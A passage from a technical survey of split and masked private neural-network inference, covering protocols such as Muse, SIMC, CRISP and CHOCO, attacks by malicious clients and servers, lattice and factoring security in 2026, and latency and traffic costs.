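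Masking also makes rounding harder than it is in split inference. GELU-Net's client sees the numbers in cleartext, so it can round away the extra fractional bits that multiplication produces. In a masked protocol neither party sees the actual number, so rounding requires a separate protocol. In CrypTFlow2 that protocol takes 4,310 bits of communication per number, more than a ReLU on the same 32-bit shares.

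Some systems reduce the work in this step by allowing small errors. Rathee and colleagues insist on exact results, because errors can add up over many layers. Cheetah (2022) allows the last bit to be wrong, and Balla (2025) notes in *SecONNds* that neural networks tolerate this error well. An error in the last bit is unlikely to change a classification, so Rathee and colleagues' objection is stronger against older shortcuts, which occasionally produce a completely wrong number.

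Cheetah reduces traffic mainly by using "silent" oblivious transfer. The two parties exchange a short random seed, and each expands it locally into millions of random transfers, which they later use up in comparisons. This shifts work from the network to the processor. Balla ran CrypTFlow2, Cheetah and HELiKs with the same silent transfers on SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier. Comparisons accounted for only 7–8% of the traffic but 61–76% of the running time. They took 140 seconds in CrypTFlow2 and HELiKs and about 60 in Cheetah.

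SecONNds removes the table lookups. For single bits, x is less than y only if x is 0 and y is 1, so the comparison takes one AND operation, and the parties can test for equality without communicating. They prepare random material for the AND operations as soon as the client connects. After this preparation, 8,192 comparisons take under 5 milliseconds, compared with about 105 milliseconds for Cheetah's method. The most efficient version merges the bits one after another, so it needs many more rounds of communication. Balla recommends a slower variant with fewer rounds for poor connections.

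SecONNds classifies an image with SqueezeNet in 2.8 seconds with a GPU, or 3.6 without one, and sends 420 mebibytes, about as much data as a short film. Among the systems discussed here, that is the best 2025 result for an image network of this size. It is fast enough for the clinic with one retinal image, if the clinic can handle the data transfer.

*Silentflow* (2025) also speeds up the generation of oblivious transfers, which it treats as the main bottleneck on small devices. It does this with trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor. The parties must then trust the chip as well as the mathematics, and Balla points out that this hardware can leak secrets through side channels such as the timing of operations.

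### Clients that tamper with their shares

All the systems so far assume that the client follows the protocol. In *Muse*, Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) described an attack in which a malicious client extracted the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only a model's predictions. The attack works on many protocols of this type, and Srinivasan and colleagues name Gazelle, Delphi, MiniONN and CrypTFlow2 among them.

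The client can cheat because the server can't check the share that the client enters. If the client adds 40 to its share, the circuit computes ReLU(z + 40) instead of ReLU(z). If z + 40 is positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the client can subtract the 40 from its new share afterwards. The client has then removed the activation function without seeing z. Without activation functions, the whole network is linear, so its final output gives the client linear equations again.

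A client can also switch neurons off by subtracting a large number from its share, so that ReLU returns zero. In the two-layer example, with p = 101 and the input (1, 4), it could proceed as follows:

| What the client does to the hidden layer | Final output | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Switches both neurons off | −6 | The output constant is −6 |
| Same, then adds 1 to its new share of the first neuron | −1 | The first output weight is 5 |
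| Same, then adds 1 to its new share of the second neuron | −4 | The second output weight is 2 |
| Cancels ReLU at the first neuron, switches the second off | −11 | z₁ = (−11 + 6)/5 = −1 |
| Switches the first neuron off, cancels ReLU at the second | 20 | z₂ = (20 + 6)/2 = 13 |

The client now knows the pre-activations that Gazelle was supposed to hide. By repeating the last two rows with two other inputs, the client gets enough equations to solve for the hidden layer's weights and constants. Recovering the network's nine numbers takes nine queries, compared with three in split inference.

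Masking still slows down a cheating client, because the client sees only the final outputs in the clear. If a prediction returns ten scores and each gives one equation, the client needs about 23,550 queries instead of 785 to solve for the 235,500 unknowns in GELU-Net's 784-input layer. But the number of queries depends only on the network's number of weights, not on its depth. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the attack recovers the weights exactly and worked on networks 100 times deeper than earlier attacks could handle.

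### Tags that expose tampering

Muse prevents this by attaching a tag to every share. The server picks a secret number α, and the parties hold shares of both z and αz. If the client changes its share of z by 40, it also has to change its share of the tag by 40α. It doesn't know α, so it would have to guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of success when p = 101. Real systems use a far larger p.

The tags alone don't prevent cheating, because oblivious transfer gives the client the labels for whatever bits it requests. Lehmkuhl and colleagues therefore replace oblivious transfer with conditional disclosure of secrets, which gives the client the labels for its share only if the share matches its tag. After that, the garbled circuit prevents cheating, because a client without the right labels can't decrypt the tables.

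Muse's online phase takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as that of a similar protocol for semi-honest clients and uses 1.4 times as much traffic. Most of the overhead is in the offline phase. In their slides, Srinivasan and colleagues report that this phase takes about 2.2 times as long as Delphi's on a CIFAR-10 network and uses 20 times as much traffic. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) write in *SIMC 2.0* that both computation and communication are at least 15 times Delphi's, which is consistent with the traffic figure in the slides but not the running time. Muse was still 13 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that withstand malicious clients. Lehmkuhl and colleagues released their code as *Muse*, warning that it is an academic prototype and that some components needed for full security are incomplete.

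Xu and colleagues attribute almost 99% of Muse's traffic to the activation functions. The parties have to produce a new tag for each output by multiplying it by α, and multiplying garbled bits takes a lot of communication. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) avoids this multiplication. A bit times α is either 0 or α, so the server can prepare both answers in advance and encrypt each with the matching output label from the garbled circuit. The client holds only one of the two labels, so it can open only one answer, which gives it a share of the tag.

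For 32-bit numbers, Xu and colleagues' formulas give about 127 kilobytes per ReLU in Muse and 2.8 in SIMC, plus the circuit's gates in both cases. Chandran and colleagues found that SIMC used 23 to 29 times less traffic than Muse for whole networks and ran up to 11.4 times faster. SIMC 2.0 then made the circuit about two thirds smaller by using it only to compute the sign of z and doing the rest of ReLU outside it. With faster linear layers as well, it ran 2.3 to 4.3 times faster than SIMC.

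*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing, which splits a function into two keys instead of splitting a number into two shares. Each party holds one key, and both learn z plus a mask that neither knows. Each then applies its key to this masked number, and the two results add up to ReLU(z). This takes one round and 64 bits per ReLU for 32-bit numbers, and the same round provides the tags. However, the parties need a setup phase that creates matching keys without showing either party the other's.

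| CIFAR-10 network | SIMC | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| Offline phase | 32.8 s, 4,063 MB | 16.4 s, 78 MB |
| Online phase | 34.5 s, 2,244 MB | 22.4 s, 136 MB |

Activation functions account for only 1.36 of CRISP's 136 megabytes of online traffic. Nearly all the rest is ciphertexts for the linear layers, which split inference has to send too. Hiding the pre-activations therefore now adds very little online traffic, even with protection against cheating clients. Accuracy fell from 81.61% to 81.56%.

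CRISP's security argument is partly informal. Fang and colleagues leave out a check against selective failure attacks, in which a client tampers with a value and learns something from whether the server aborts. They argue that the attack only reveals whether all the values involved are zero, which is very unlikely in a neural network, and that the final check would catch the tampering anyway. But the server aborts when that check fails, and the client can learn from the abort, so this point needs a proof.

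Fang and colleagues also warn that combining SIMC with reusable garbled circuits to save traffic could let the client learn the inputs and outputs of the activation functions. In a test, they used these values to recover a fully connected layer almost exactly with ordinary linear regression. SIMC as published makes new circuits for every prediction, so the attack doesn't apply to it.

Muse, SIMC, SIMC 2.0 and CRISP all still trust the server to follow the protocol. Lehmkuhl and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the single server usually has a reputation to lose, while the many clients can easily stay anonymous.

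## What the server can learn about the client's data

Muse and its successors check the client's behavior but assume the server follows the protocol. The server never holds the secret key, so the client's data is safe from a server that does follow it. If the server is malicious, the data's safety depends on details such as how many keys the client uses and how the client's software handles errors.

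### The guarantee against a semi-honest server

Cryptographers use a game to define what encryption hides. The attacker gets the public key, so it can encrypt any message, and picks two messages of the same length, such as two retinal images. The key holder tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker then guesses which image it contains. The scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attack, or CPA-secure, if no efficient attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Paillier, BFV and CKKS are all CPA-secure as long as the mathematical problems behind them are hard.

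In split inference, the server receives new ciphertexts at every layer, and they depend on what it sent before. Akavia, Gentry and colleagues (2022) prove in *Achievable CCA2 Relaxation for Homomorphic Encryption* that CPA security is still enough against a semi-honest server if the numbers the client encrypts in its replies depend only on its input. The basic loop meets this condition because the weights are fixed, so the image determines each layer's activations. Anyone who knew the image and the weights could compute the activations and encrypt them, producing all the client's messages without the secret key. A server that could use these messages to tell two images apart could therefore also win the CPA game.

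Strictly speaking, defenses such as sign flips and shuffling don't meet this condition, because the client's replies also depend on the server's random choices. But the server makes those choices itself, so the same argument seems to work.

CPA security protects only the contents of the ciphertexts. The security game compares messages of equal length, so it doesn't guarantee that message size stays hidden. This matters for inputs of varying length, such as text, but not for a digit recognizer whose images all have 784 pixels. The server also sees who connects, when and how often, so a hospital that sells predictions to a clinic can count the clinic's patients.

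The server can also measure how long the client takes to reply at each layer. If the client's software processes some numbers more slowly than others, the delay reveals something about the pre-activations. The client could leak more if it saved time by encrypting zero once and reusing the ciphertext, because the server would then see exactly which neurons' outputs ReLU had set to zero.

### One query that reveals the input

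A malicious server can send the client any ciphertext. It might return the client's own encrypted image, the sum of two unrelated layers' outputs, or a ciphertext copied from somewhere else. The client treats it like any other pre-activation.

Akavia and colleagues study this situation for a whole family of protocols, which they call client-aided. The client generates the keys and sends its encrypted input. During the computation, the server may send the client a ciphertext e and the name of a function G, and the client returns

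Enc(G(Dec(e))).

The server sends a final message from which the client obtains its output. G can be a comparison, a minimum, the solution of a system of linear equations, or ReLU. It can also leave the number unchanged, in which case the client only refreshes the noise.

CPA security is not enough here, even though the server receives only ciphertexts. *On the Privacy of Protocols based on CPA-Secure Homomorphic Encryption* (Akavia and Vald, 2021) showed this with a scheme built to fail, and the later paper with Gentry and Halevi gives the full construction. It combines a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, with any CPA-secure scheme that has a large enough range of messages. Whoever generates the keys picks a random secret message m\* and adds Enc(m\*) and f(m\*) to the public key.

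Messages in the new scheme are pairs (m₁, m₂). The encryption procedure first compares f(m₂) with f(m\*). If they match, it outputs the pair unencrypted; otherwise, it encrypts both halves. This flaw doesn't affect the CPA game, because the attacker would have to submit m\* to exploit it, and it can't find m\* from f(m\*) or Enc(m\*).

The server doesn't need to know m\* to exploit the flaw:

1. The client encrypts its input x as the pair (Enc(x), Enc(x)) and sends it.
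2. The server replaces the second half with the Enc(m\*) from the public key and asks the client to refresh the result.
3. The client decrypts the pair to (x, m\*) and encrypts it again. The encryption procedure recognizes m\* and outputs (x, m\*) in the clear.
4. The server reads x.

No real scheme has such a trapdoor in its public key, so this isn't an attack on BFV, CKKS or Paillier. But it shows that CPA security alone doesn't imply that a client-aided protocol is private against a malicious server. Any claim that the protocol is private in this sense needs a further argument about the particular scheme or how the client uses it.

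### A stronger definition

CCA2, the strongest of the usual security definitions, lets the attacker ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one whose contents it has to guess. No homomorphic scheme can meet this definition, because the attacker could add 1 to the forbidden ciphertext, ask for the decryption of the result, and subtract 1.

Akavia and colleagues therefore propose a definition between the two, called funcCPA. The attacker plays the CPA game but may also submit any ciphertext e, even a malformed one, together with a function G, and receive Enc(G(Dec(e))). The scheme is funcCPA-secure if the attacker still can't do better than chance at guessing which message was encrypted. A client in a client-aided protocol gives the same replies, so a server that broke the protocol's privacy would also break the scheme under this definition. Every client-aided protocol that uses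 a funcCPA-secure scheme is therefore private against malicious servers.

One way to get such a scheme is to "sanitize" ciphertexts, which means randomizing them so thoroughly that even someone with the secret key can't distinguish two ciphertexts of the same message. The server could then compute Enc(G(Dec(e))) homomorphically on its own and get something indistinguishable from the client's reply, so it learns nothing new from the reply. Paillier ciphertexts are easy to sanitize by multiplying them by a fresh encryption of zero. With Paillier, however, the argument covers only functions that can be computed on its ciphertexts, which excludes ReLU.

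A fully homomorphic scheme can compute ReLU, but sanitizing ciphertexts is much slower in such a scheme. *How to Handle Invalid Queries for Malicious-Private Protocols Based on Homomorphic Encryption* (Nuida, 2022) describes one example, in which sanitizing passes each ciphertext through a series of "washing cycles" that resemble bootstrapping. Split inference exists largely to avoid this kind of computation.

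### A new key for every layer

A solution with much less overhead is to use a leveled scheme, in which each ciphertext belongs to a numbered level with its own keys. The client decrypts a query with the key for its level and encrypts the reply under the key for the next level down. The keys for different levels must be independent. Akavia and colleagues prove that the leveled versions of BFV and its close relatives BV and BGV meet a leveled form of funcCPA, assuming only that they are CPA-secure.

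In split inference, this means using a new key pair for each linear layer. In the earlier two-layer example, the client encrypts its input under key A and its hidden activations under key B. It uses B's secret key only to decrypt the final output, which it does not share. Nothing the server receives depends on B's secret key, so CPA security applies to B, and the server cannot feasibly distinguish the client's reply from an encryption of zeros. Once the reply is replaced with an encryption of zeros, nothing the server receives depends on A's secret key, so CPA security also protects the input. In a deeper network, the same argument applies to each key in turn, from the last to the first. The client can reuse the same sequence of keys for many predictions, since the definition allows any number of queries at each level.

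The proof requires any helper keys the server needs to encrypt one level's secret key under the next level's public key. Gazelle's rotation keys don't meet this condition. Each one lets the server convert a rotated ciphertext back to the original key, so it contains information about a secret key encrypted under that same key. Extending the proof to Gazelle would require the extra assumption, called circular security, that publishing such keys is safe. The coefficient encoding of Huang, Lu and colleagues needs no rotation keys, so it avoids this problem. The proof uses nothing specific to lattices, so a GELU-Net client could presumably get the same protection by generating a Paillier key pair for each layer.

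The proof doesn't apply to GELU-Net, whose client generates a single key pair. With a lattice scheme, a single key lets the server make the client decrypt a ciphertext to the client's own secret key, s. In the simplified notation from the first section, the client decrypts (u, v) by computing v − u·s and dividing by Δ. If the server sends u = −Δ and v = 0, the client computes Δs and divides by Δ, which gives s as the "message". If the client only refreshes the ciphertext, it returns an encryption of s.

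Letting the server obtain an encryption of the client's secret key is not known to be harmful, since bootstrapping also requires the client to publish one. But it makes security difficult to prove. Akavia and colleagues show that if BV or BGV is funcCPA-secure with a single key, then publishing the encrypted key is also safe. When they wrote, it was a long-standing open problem whether the usual assumptions imply that publishing it is safe.

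### Error messages

Nuida found that the 2021 preprint hadn't considered what happens if the server sends an invalid ciphertext. If the client rejects it and stops, the rejection itself can reveal a bit of the client's data.

Nuida's example uses FHEW, a scheme that encrypts single bits. Suppose all its numbers are modulo 64. A ciphertext of 0 then hides a number within 4 of 0, and a ciphertext of 1 hides a number within 4 of 16. The server takes a ciphertext from the client and adds 16 to the hidden number. If the bit was 0, the result is a valid encryption of 1. If the bit was 1, the hidden number is now near 32, which is valid for neither bit. The server sends the shifted ciphertext to the client, and if the client rejects it, the server learns that the bit was 1. This attack works even against the sanitized version of FHEW.

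Nuida's remedy is a "silent abort", in which the client answers an invalid query with a fresh encryption of 0 and continues the protocol. He proves that this is private if the scheme is CPA-secure, sanitizable and circular secure, but leaves open whether a similar result holds for additively homomorphic schemes such as Paillier. Akavia and colleagues reply that their theorem holds however the client treats invalid ciphertexts, provided that the security definition treats them the same way. But their proofs for particular schemes rely on every query getting an encrypted answer, so they don't cover a client that visibly rejects some queries.

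The client's software can leak data through its errors, even though BFV decryption always rounds to some message and so leaves no malformed ciphertexts to reject. Suppose a client stops with an overflow error whenever a decrypted number exceeds 32,767. The server adds 32,640 to an encrypted pixel, whose value is between 0 and 255, and returns the result as a pre-activation. The client fails if the pixel is 128 or more and continues otherwise. Each time the client retries with the same image, the server can halve the remaining range, so eight attempts reveal the pixel exactly. No encryption scheme prevents this, nor do new keys for each layer, so the client has to hide its errors from the server.

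### When decrypted CKKS results reach the server

In 2021 Li and Micciancio found a different weakness, which affects CKKS and doesn't require a malicious server. To decrypt a CKKS ciphertext, the key holder computes v − u·s and treats the result, which is the message plus the error, as an approximate answer. Anyone who has both the ciphertext and that answer can recover the key.

Take a toy version with numbers modulo 101, the secret key s = 5 and a ciphertext with u = 20. The scaled message is 30 and the error is 2, so v = 20·5 + 32 = 132, which is 31 modulo 101. The client decrypts this to 32. If the server learns the 32, it has

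20·s = 31 − 32 = −1 (mod 101),

and the only solution is s = 5. With real polynomials, the server solves the same kind of equation for all the coefficients of s, and it can then decrypt everything the client has encrypted under that key.

BFV would have rounded the 32 to 30 first. The server would then know only that 20·s is close to 31 − 30, and finding s from many such approximate equations is the Ring-LWE problem. This protection requires the noise to stay within its limit, because a rounding failure would again reveal something about the error.

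Akavia and Vald point out that the attack fails if the scheme is exact or if the attacker never sees decrypted data. It doesn't apply to the basic loop, because the client re-encrypts every number before returning it and keeps the final scores. It could apply once the results leave the client's machine. For example, a clinic might send the hospital its raw scores to dispute a wrong prediction, or upload them to a shared database. With CKKS, the last digits of each score contain part of the error. Telling the hospital only "disease" or "no disease" reveals far less, and using a new key for each prediction would limit the damage to one image.

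### Wrong answers

Privacy against a malicious server doesn't guarantee correct answers. The server could run a smaller network to save money, use outdated weights or return random scores, and nothing in the basic protocol would reveal it. FuncCPA doesn't address correctness, and Nuida remarks that correctness against malicious servers seems hard to ensure.

The client can check the server's answers by mixing in images whose correct labels it already knows. Encryption makes this check more effective because the server can't tell which images are tests. If the server gives bad answers to one query in ten, 20 tests have an 88% chance of catching at least one. But the network may also mislabel an image when the server runs it correctly, so the client needs enough tests to measure the network's accuracy. A server that consistently runs a slightly worse network than it advertises would be hard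 to catch.

Wrong answers can also harm privacy. Suppose the hospital changes the network's last layer so that the "disease" score depends on a different image feature, such as one correlated with the patient's age. If the clinic refers every patient with a high score to that hospital, the hospital learns the feature by seeing who arrives. The funcCPA guarantee covers the messages in the protocol, not what the client does with the result.

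### Factoring in 2026

All of these guarantees depend on the underlying mathematical problems being hard. For Paillier, these include factoring n, as in RSA. From 2020 to September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. Then two researchers using AI coding agents broke the record within 16 days of each other. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number and considers 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organizations with large numbers of GPUs.

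Piva and colleagues used 1,024-bit Paillier keys in their 2008 experiments. A server that stored ciphertexts from such a system might now be able to decrypt them. Keys of 2,048 bits are still far beyond the factoring record, but doubling the key length makes a full exponentiation roughly eight times slower in an already slow scheme.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems, so it is unclear whether the discoveries affect factoring. They said the weaknesses don't affect the new US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. According to Goldwasser, US authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat. Still, lattice schemes are also much faster, so there is now little reason to choose Paillier for a new system.

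### Lattices in 2026

The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 raises harder questions about the security of BFV and CKKS. CIRG's assessment doesn't mention homomorphic encryption, and neither CIRG, Ryan nor Goldwasser estimates how much computation an attack would take at the sizes that homomorphic encryption uses. This can't be calculated from the running time of about n^(log n), because the exponent also contains an unknown constant. For Gazelle's n of 2,048, a constant of 1 (with logarithms to base 2) would give 2^121 steps, while a constant of 10 would give 2^1210. Ryan says the modulus and the size of the errors also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds.

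BFV and CKKS have a larger n than the current standards and normally use only one polynomial, and both differences favor the attack. According to CIRG's footnotes, the standards reach higher security levels by combining more polynomials of the same length, and the attack's difficulty rises steeply with the number combined.

In April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE, but the algorithm contained an error. Before the error was known, *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* (Smart, 2024) considered what the attack would mean for homomorphic encryption. On the OpenFHE software library's forum (*The Paper*, 2024), one participant quoted Smart's conclusion that the attack should apply to BGV but would have to improve considerably to apply to TFHE, a scheme that works on small messages. The participant explained that BGV, BFV and CKKS choose n and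 the modulus q in a ratio closer to the one Chen's algorithm needed. Split inference can use a smaller q than running a whole network under encryption, which should make it less exposed to attacks of this kind.

Researchers had already found quantum weaknesses in related systems. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), a fast quantum attack breaks Gentry's original 2009 scheme if it uses the same type of polynomials as today's standards. BFV and CKKS rest on a different problem, so that attack doesn't break them. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey from the month before Anthropic's announcement, concluded that the earlier quantum algorithms for such lattices mattered for the theoretical foundations of Ring-LWE but not for its practical security.

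Another new line of attack for ordinary computers, separate from Anthropic's, uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption about how slowly certain logic problems can be solved. Smart (2026) had ChatGPT write an exposition, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, which applies the idea to Ring-LWE when the secret key consists of zeros and ones and the errors are small. The attack takes time 2^(O(N/√log N)), where N measures the size of the problem, so the exponent grows only slightly more slowly than N. The exposition does not claim that the attack is practical, because the method would be faster than existing ones only when N is astronomically large.

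CIRG advises users of the standards to choose the highest security level their application can support and to make schemes easy to replace. Goldwasser likewise recommends parameters large enough to withstand further AI-driven attacks. The usual way to add security to BFV and CKKS is to make the polynomials longer, but this helps much less against the new quantum algorithm than cryptographers used to think. Using several shorter polynomials, as the standards do, or lattices without polynomial structure would at least partly avoid the problem but would slow encrypted computation.

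## Round trips, traffic and the client's workload

The client waits for the network as well as for the computation. If T is the time from the first encryption to the final prediction, then

T = Σ (Eᵢ + Sᵢ + Dᵢ + Aᵢ) + R·d + B/v.

For each linear layer i, the client takes time Eᵢ to encrypt the input, Dᵢ to decrypt the output and Aᵢ to apply the activation function, and the server takes Sᵢ to compute the layer. R is the number of round trips, and d is the round-trip delay for a tiny message. B is the traffic in bytes, and v is the bandwidth in bytes per second.

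The formula slightly overstates the total when steps overlap, for example when the client decrypts one ciphertext while the next is still arriving. The round-trip delays within one prediction can't overlap, because each layer needs the previous layer's results.

### A shallow and a deep network

Take a shallow network with 4 activation layers and a deep one with 49, about as many as ResNet-50 has. They have 5 and 50 linear layers, and so need 5 and 50 round trips. Suppose each layer's numbers fit in one Gazelle ciphertext and the server needs 10 milliseconds per layer, close to Gazelle's time for a small convolution. The client needs about 0.3 milliseconds to decrypt and encrypt. Each round trip moves 64 kilobytes, which takes 5.2 milliseconds at 100 megabits per second. In milliseconds, the totals are:

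| Network and delay | Computing | Transfer | Delay | Total | Total if cryptography took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 1 ms | 52 | 26 | 5 | 83 | 31 |
| Shallow, 50 ms | 52 | 26 | 250 | 328 | 276 |
| Deep, 1 ms | 516 | 262 | 50 | 828 | 312 |
| Deep, 50 ms | 516 | 262 | 2,500 | 3,278 | 2,762 |

At 50 milliseconds, delay makes up 76% of the wait in both neural networks, and the wait would fall by only 16% even if the cryptography took no time. Depth doesn't change these shares, because each extra layer adds computing, transfer and delay in the same proportion. Delay makes up most of the wait when a round trip takes longer than the computing and transfer for one layer.

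Large image networks need much more computation per layer. GALA took about 33 seconds for ResNet-50 on a local network, so 50 round trips at 50 milliseconds would add only 2.5 seconds. But if a chip like the one Reagen and colleagues designed brought the server close to the speed of unencrypted inference, those 2.5 seconds would be a large part of the wait. Reagen and colleagues left the network bottleneck out of their study and expected better protocols and technologies such as 5G to help, but a faster connection mainly shortens the transfer time. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip between machines 5,000 kilometers apart takes at least 50 milliseconds. To reduce the total delay from round trips further, the provider needs a closer server or a neural network with fewer activation layers.

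### Counting the ciphertexts

GELU-Net sends every number in its own ciphertext. For a network with n layers of m neurons each, counting the input as a layer, Zhang and colleagues give the traffic of one prediction as 2m(n − 1) ciphertexts, which is 8,000 when m = 1,000 and n = 5. A Paillier ciphertext is 512 bytes with a 2,048-bit key, so the total is 4.1 megabytes. Gazelle's packing fits each layer's 1,000 numbers into one 32-kilobyte ciphertext, so the same network needs eight ciphertexts, or about 0.26 megabytes.

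Packing reduces traffic only when enough of the slots are filled. A packed ciphertext is as large as 64 Paillier ciphertexts, so GELU-Net sends less data for layers with fewer than 64 neurons.

Zhang and colleagues timed single predictions in three settings. In the local setting, both parties used workstations on the same network. In the cloud setting, both used virtual machines in one data center. In the mixed setting, the server was in the cloud and the client was a workstation elsewhere.

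| Network | Both in the cloud | Both local | Server in the cloud, client local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hidden neurons | 0.156 s | 0.281 s | 0.381 s |
| 300 hidden neurons | 59.7 s | 107.4 s | 147.5 s |
| Conv-1 | 37.5 s | 67.5 s | 91.3 s |
| LeNet-5 | 47.5 s | 85.5 s | 126.7 s |

They attribute the differences to the network, but delay can't be the whole explanation. All four networks took almost exactly 56% as long in the cloud as they did locally, as would be expected if the cloud machines had faster processors. Moving only the server to the cloud added 41 seconds for LeNet-5, but its five round trips, at 50 milliseconds each, would add only a quarter of a second. Sending each of LeNet-5's roughly 1,300 hidden values in a separate message could account for the 41 seconds, but the network with only 300 hidden neurons also took 40 seconds longer. The measurements show that GELU-Net ran much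 slower over a longer connection, but not how much of the slowdown is unavoidable in split inference.

### Four designs on the same machines

Xie and colleagues compared BAYHENN with CryptoNets, GELU-Net and Gazelle on the same server and client, connected at 100 megabits per second. They used LeNet-5 to classify handwritten digits and a version of AlexNet, a larger image classifier, to detect breast cancer in tissue images. Their reported times include setup and communication.

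| Design | LeNet-5 time | LeNet-5 traffic | AlexNet time | AlexNet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets | 3,593 s | 595.5 MB | Did not finish in acceptable time | Not reported |
| GELU-Net | 107.5 s | 0.83 MB | 4,756 s | 2.48 MB |
| Gazelle | 6.29 s | 77.95 MB | 21.64 s | 252.6 MB |
| BAYHENN | 1.36 s | 0.81 MB | 4.17 s | 6.32 MB |

Letting the client see the intermediate values reduces traffic. BAYHENN and Gazelle both use packed BFV ciphertexts with the same polynomial length, but BAYHENN's client applies ReLU in the clear, which cuts traffic on LeNet-5 by a factor of 96. Packing values into ciphertexts also speeds up inference. GELU-Net and BAYHENN both let the client see the intermediate values and send about the same amount of data for LeNet-5, but BAYHENN is 79 times faster. On AlexNet, BAYHENN is 1,140 times faster, even though it sends more than twice as much data.

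Whether Gazelle or BAYHENN is faster depends on the connection. Sending Gazelle's 77.95 megabytes at 100 megabits per second takes 6.2 seconds, which is nearly all of its running time. BAYHENN's transfer takes less than 0.1 seconds, so a faster connection would hardly help it. Juvekar and colleagues ran a similar digit network in 0.81 seconds with 70 megabytes of traffic, so Gazelle would probably be faster than BAYHENN on a fast local network.

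BAYHENN's random weights don't protect the model, so its row is most useful as an estimate for split inference with packing. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic because the server runs four copies of the network for each prediction. GELU-Net's row may be too favorable. LeNet-5 requires the parties to exchange about 3,400 numbers, so the row's traffic works out to roughly 250 bytes per number. That matches the ciphertext size for 1,024-bit Paillier keys. Safer 2,048-bit keys would double the traffic and take several times as long.

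Newer masked protocols such as CRISP have narrowed the traffic gap since 2019.

### Staying online

A client in split inference has to stay available until the last layer, unlike a CryptoNets client. Biswas and colleagues consider this manageable for Safhire, because each round usually takes only seconds and a client that loses its connection can resume the session. The traffic is a bigger burden, at up to 170 megabytes for ResNet-20 and 499 megabytes for the larger ResNet-18.

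Safhire's client can also take over some of the server's work by sending more data. The server must gather its results into a few ciphertexts before replying, which requires key switching, the same kind of slow operation that follows a rotation. In one tested configuration, the server needs 0.5 key switches per output instead of 2.5 if the client sends six related ciphertexts in place of each one. This is worthwhile on a fast connection but not on a slow one. With a GPU on the server and a 10-megabit-per-second connection, ResNet-20 took 25.7 seconds. The connection could carry at most 32 megabytes in that time, so this run must have transferred far less than the maximum of 170 megabytes.

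### Sharing the round trips among many inputs

A client with many inputs can process them together so that they share each round trip. *nGraph-HE2* (Boemer, Cammarota and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach with CKKS, packing thousands of images together as CryptoNets does.

They also doubled the number of images per ciphertext. Each CKKS slot can hold a complex number, so the client stores a pixel a from one image and a pixel b from another as a + bi. Multiplying by a real weight w gives wa + wbi, which keeps the two images separate. Squaring the slot gives a² − b² + 2abi, which mixes them, so this packing doesn't work for a network that squares encrypted values. A linear layer with unencrypted weights never multiplies two ciphertexts, so split inference can use the packing for all such layers.

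On a version of the CryptoNets network with ReLU, a batch of 2,048 images took 0.50 seconds with both parties on one machine and 0.69 seconds over a local network. The networked run processed 2,959 images per second, with 0.03 megabytes of traffic per image.

Boemer and colleagues then ran MobileNetV2, a compact network for full-sized photographs, on batches of 4,096 images:

| | MobileNetV2, 224-by-224 images |
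|---|---|
| Time with both parties on one machine | 529 s |
| Time over a local network | 1,559 s |
| Traffic per image | 206.9 MB |
| Client's memory | 56.9 GB |
| Server's memory | 324.3 GB |

Communication took about two thirds of the running time, even on a local network at 9.4 gigabits per second. The whole batch requires about 850 gigabytes of traffic, which would take almost 19 hours at 100 megabits per second. A client with a single photograph would have to transfer just as much, because nearly empty ciphertexts are as large as full ones. This layout therefore suits parties with a fast connection, such as two data centers, better than a hospital and a clinic.

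### Clients with little computing power

Van der Hagen and Lucia (2021), in *Practical Encrypted Computing for IoT Clients*, studied small battery-powered devices. On a 528-megahertz ARM processor, the client spent over 99% of its computing time on encryption and decryption, and almost none on the activation functions, which are the reason for involving the client.

Their system, CHOCO, reduces this work by using smaller ciphertexts. In a convolution, the server sometimes has to rotate the numbers within one image channel without mixing in numbers from the neighboring channel. To turn 1, 2, 3, 4 into 2, 3, 4, 1, it would normally rotate the ciphertext twice, multiply both copies by zeros and ones to remove the unwanted numbers, and add the results. CHOCO's client instead packs 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, so one rotation is enough. In one setting, this leaves 59 of the original 62 bits of room for noise,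 compared with 33 for the usual method. Together with other savings, this packing let van der Hagen and Lucia halve the size of the ciphertexts from the software library's default.

CHOCO needed 22.2 megabytes of traffic for VGG16 on small images and 13.8 for SqueezeNet. Van der Hagen and Lucia report that it used nearly 90 times less traffic than Gazelle in the closest comparison. Much of that reduction must come from leaving out the garbled circuits, which CHOCO can do because it is not designed to hide the model.

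The client's cryptography would still take 25 times as long on average as running the entire network unencrypted on the device, even with an existing design for accelerating about half of the cryptographic work. Van der Hagen and Lucia therefore designed a chip that handles all of encryption and decryption. In simulations, it encrypts a ciphertext in 0.66 milliseconds, 417 times faster than software. With this chip, the client's computing takes less than half as long as local inference.

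Communication cancels out this gain in speed. Over Bluetooth at 22 megabits per second, CHOCO would take 24 times as long as local inference on average. It would use 37% less of the device's energy than local inference for VGG16, but 82.5% more for SqueezeNet. VGG16 performs about 14 million multiplications per megabyte of traffic and SqueezeNet about 2.4 million, so offloading VGG16 saves the device more work per megabyte. Van der Hagen and Lucia also argue for offloading on the grounds that the provider can update one copy of a model on a server and offer models too large for the device.

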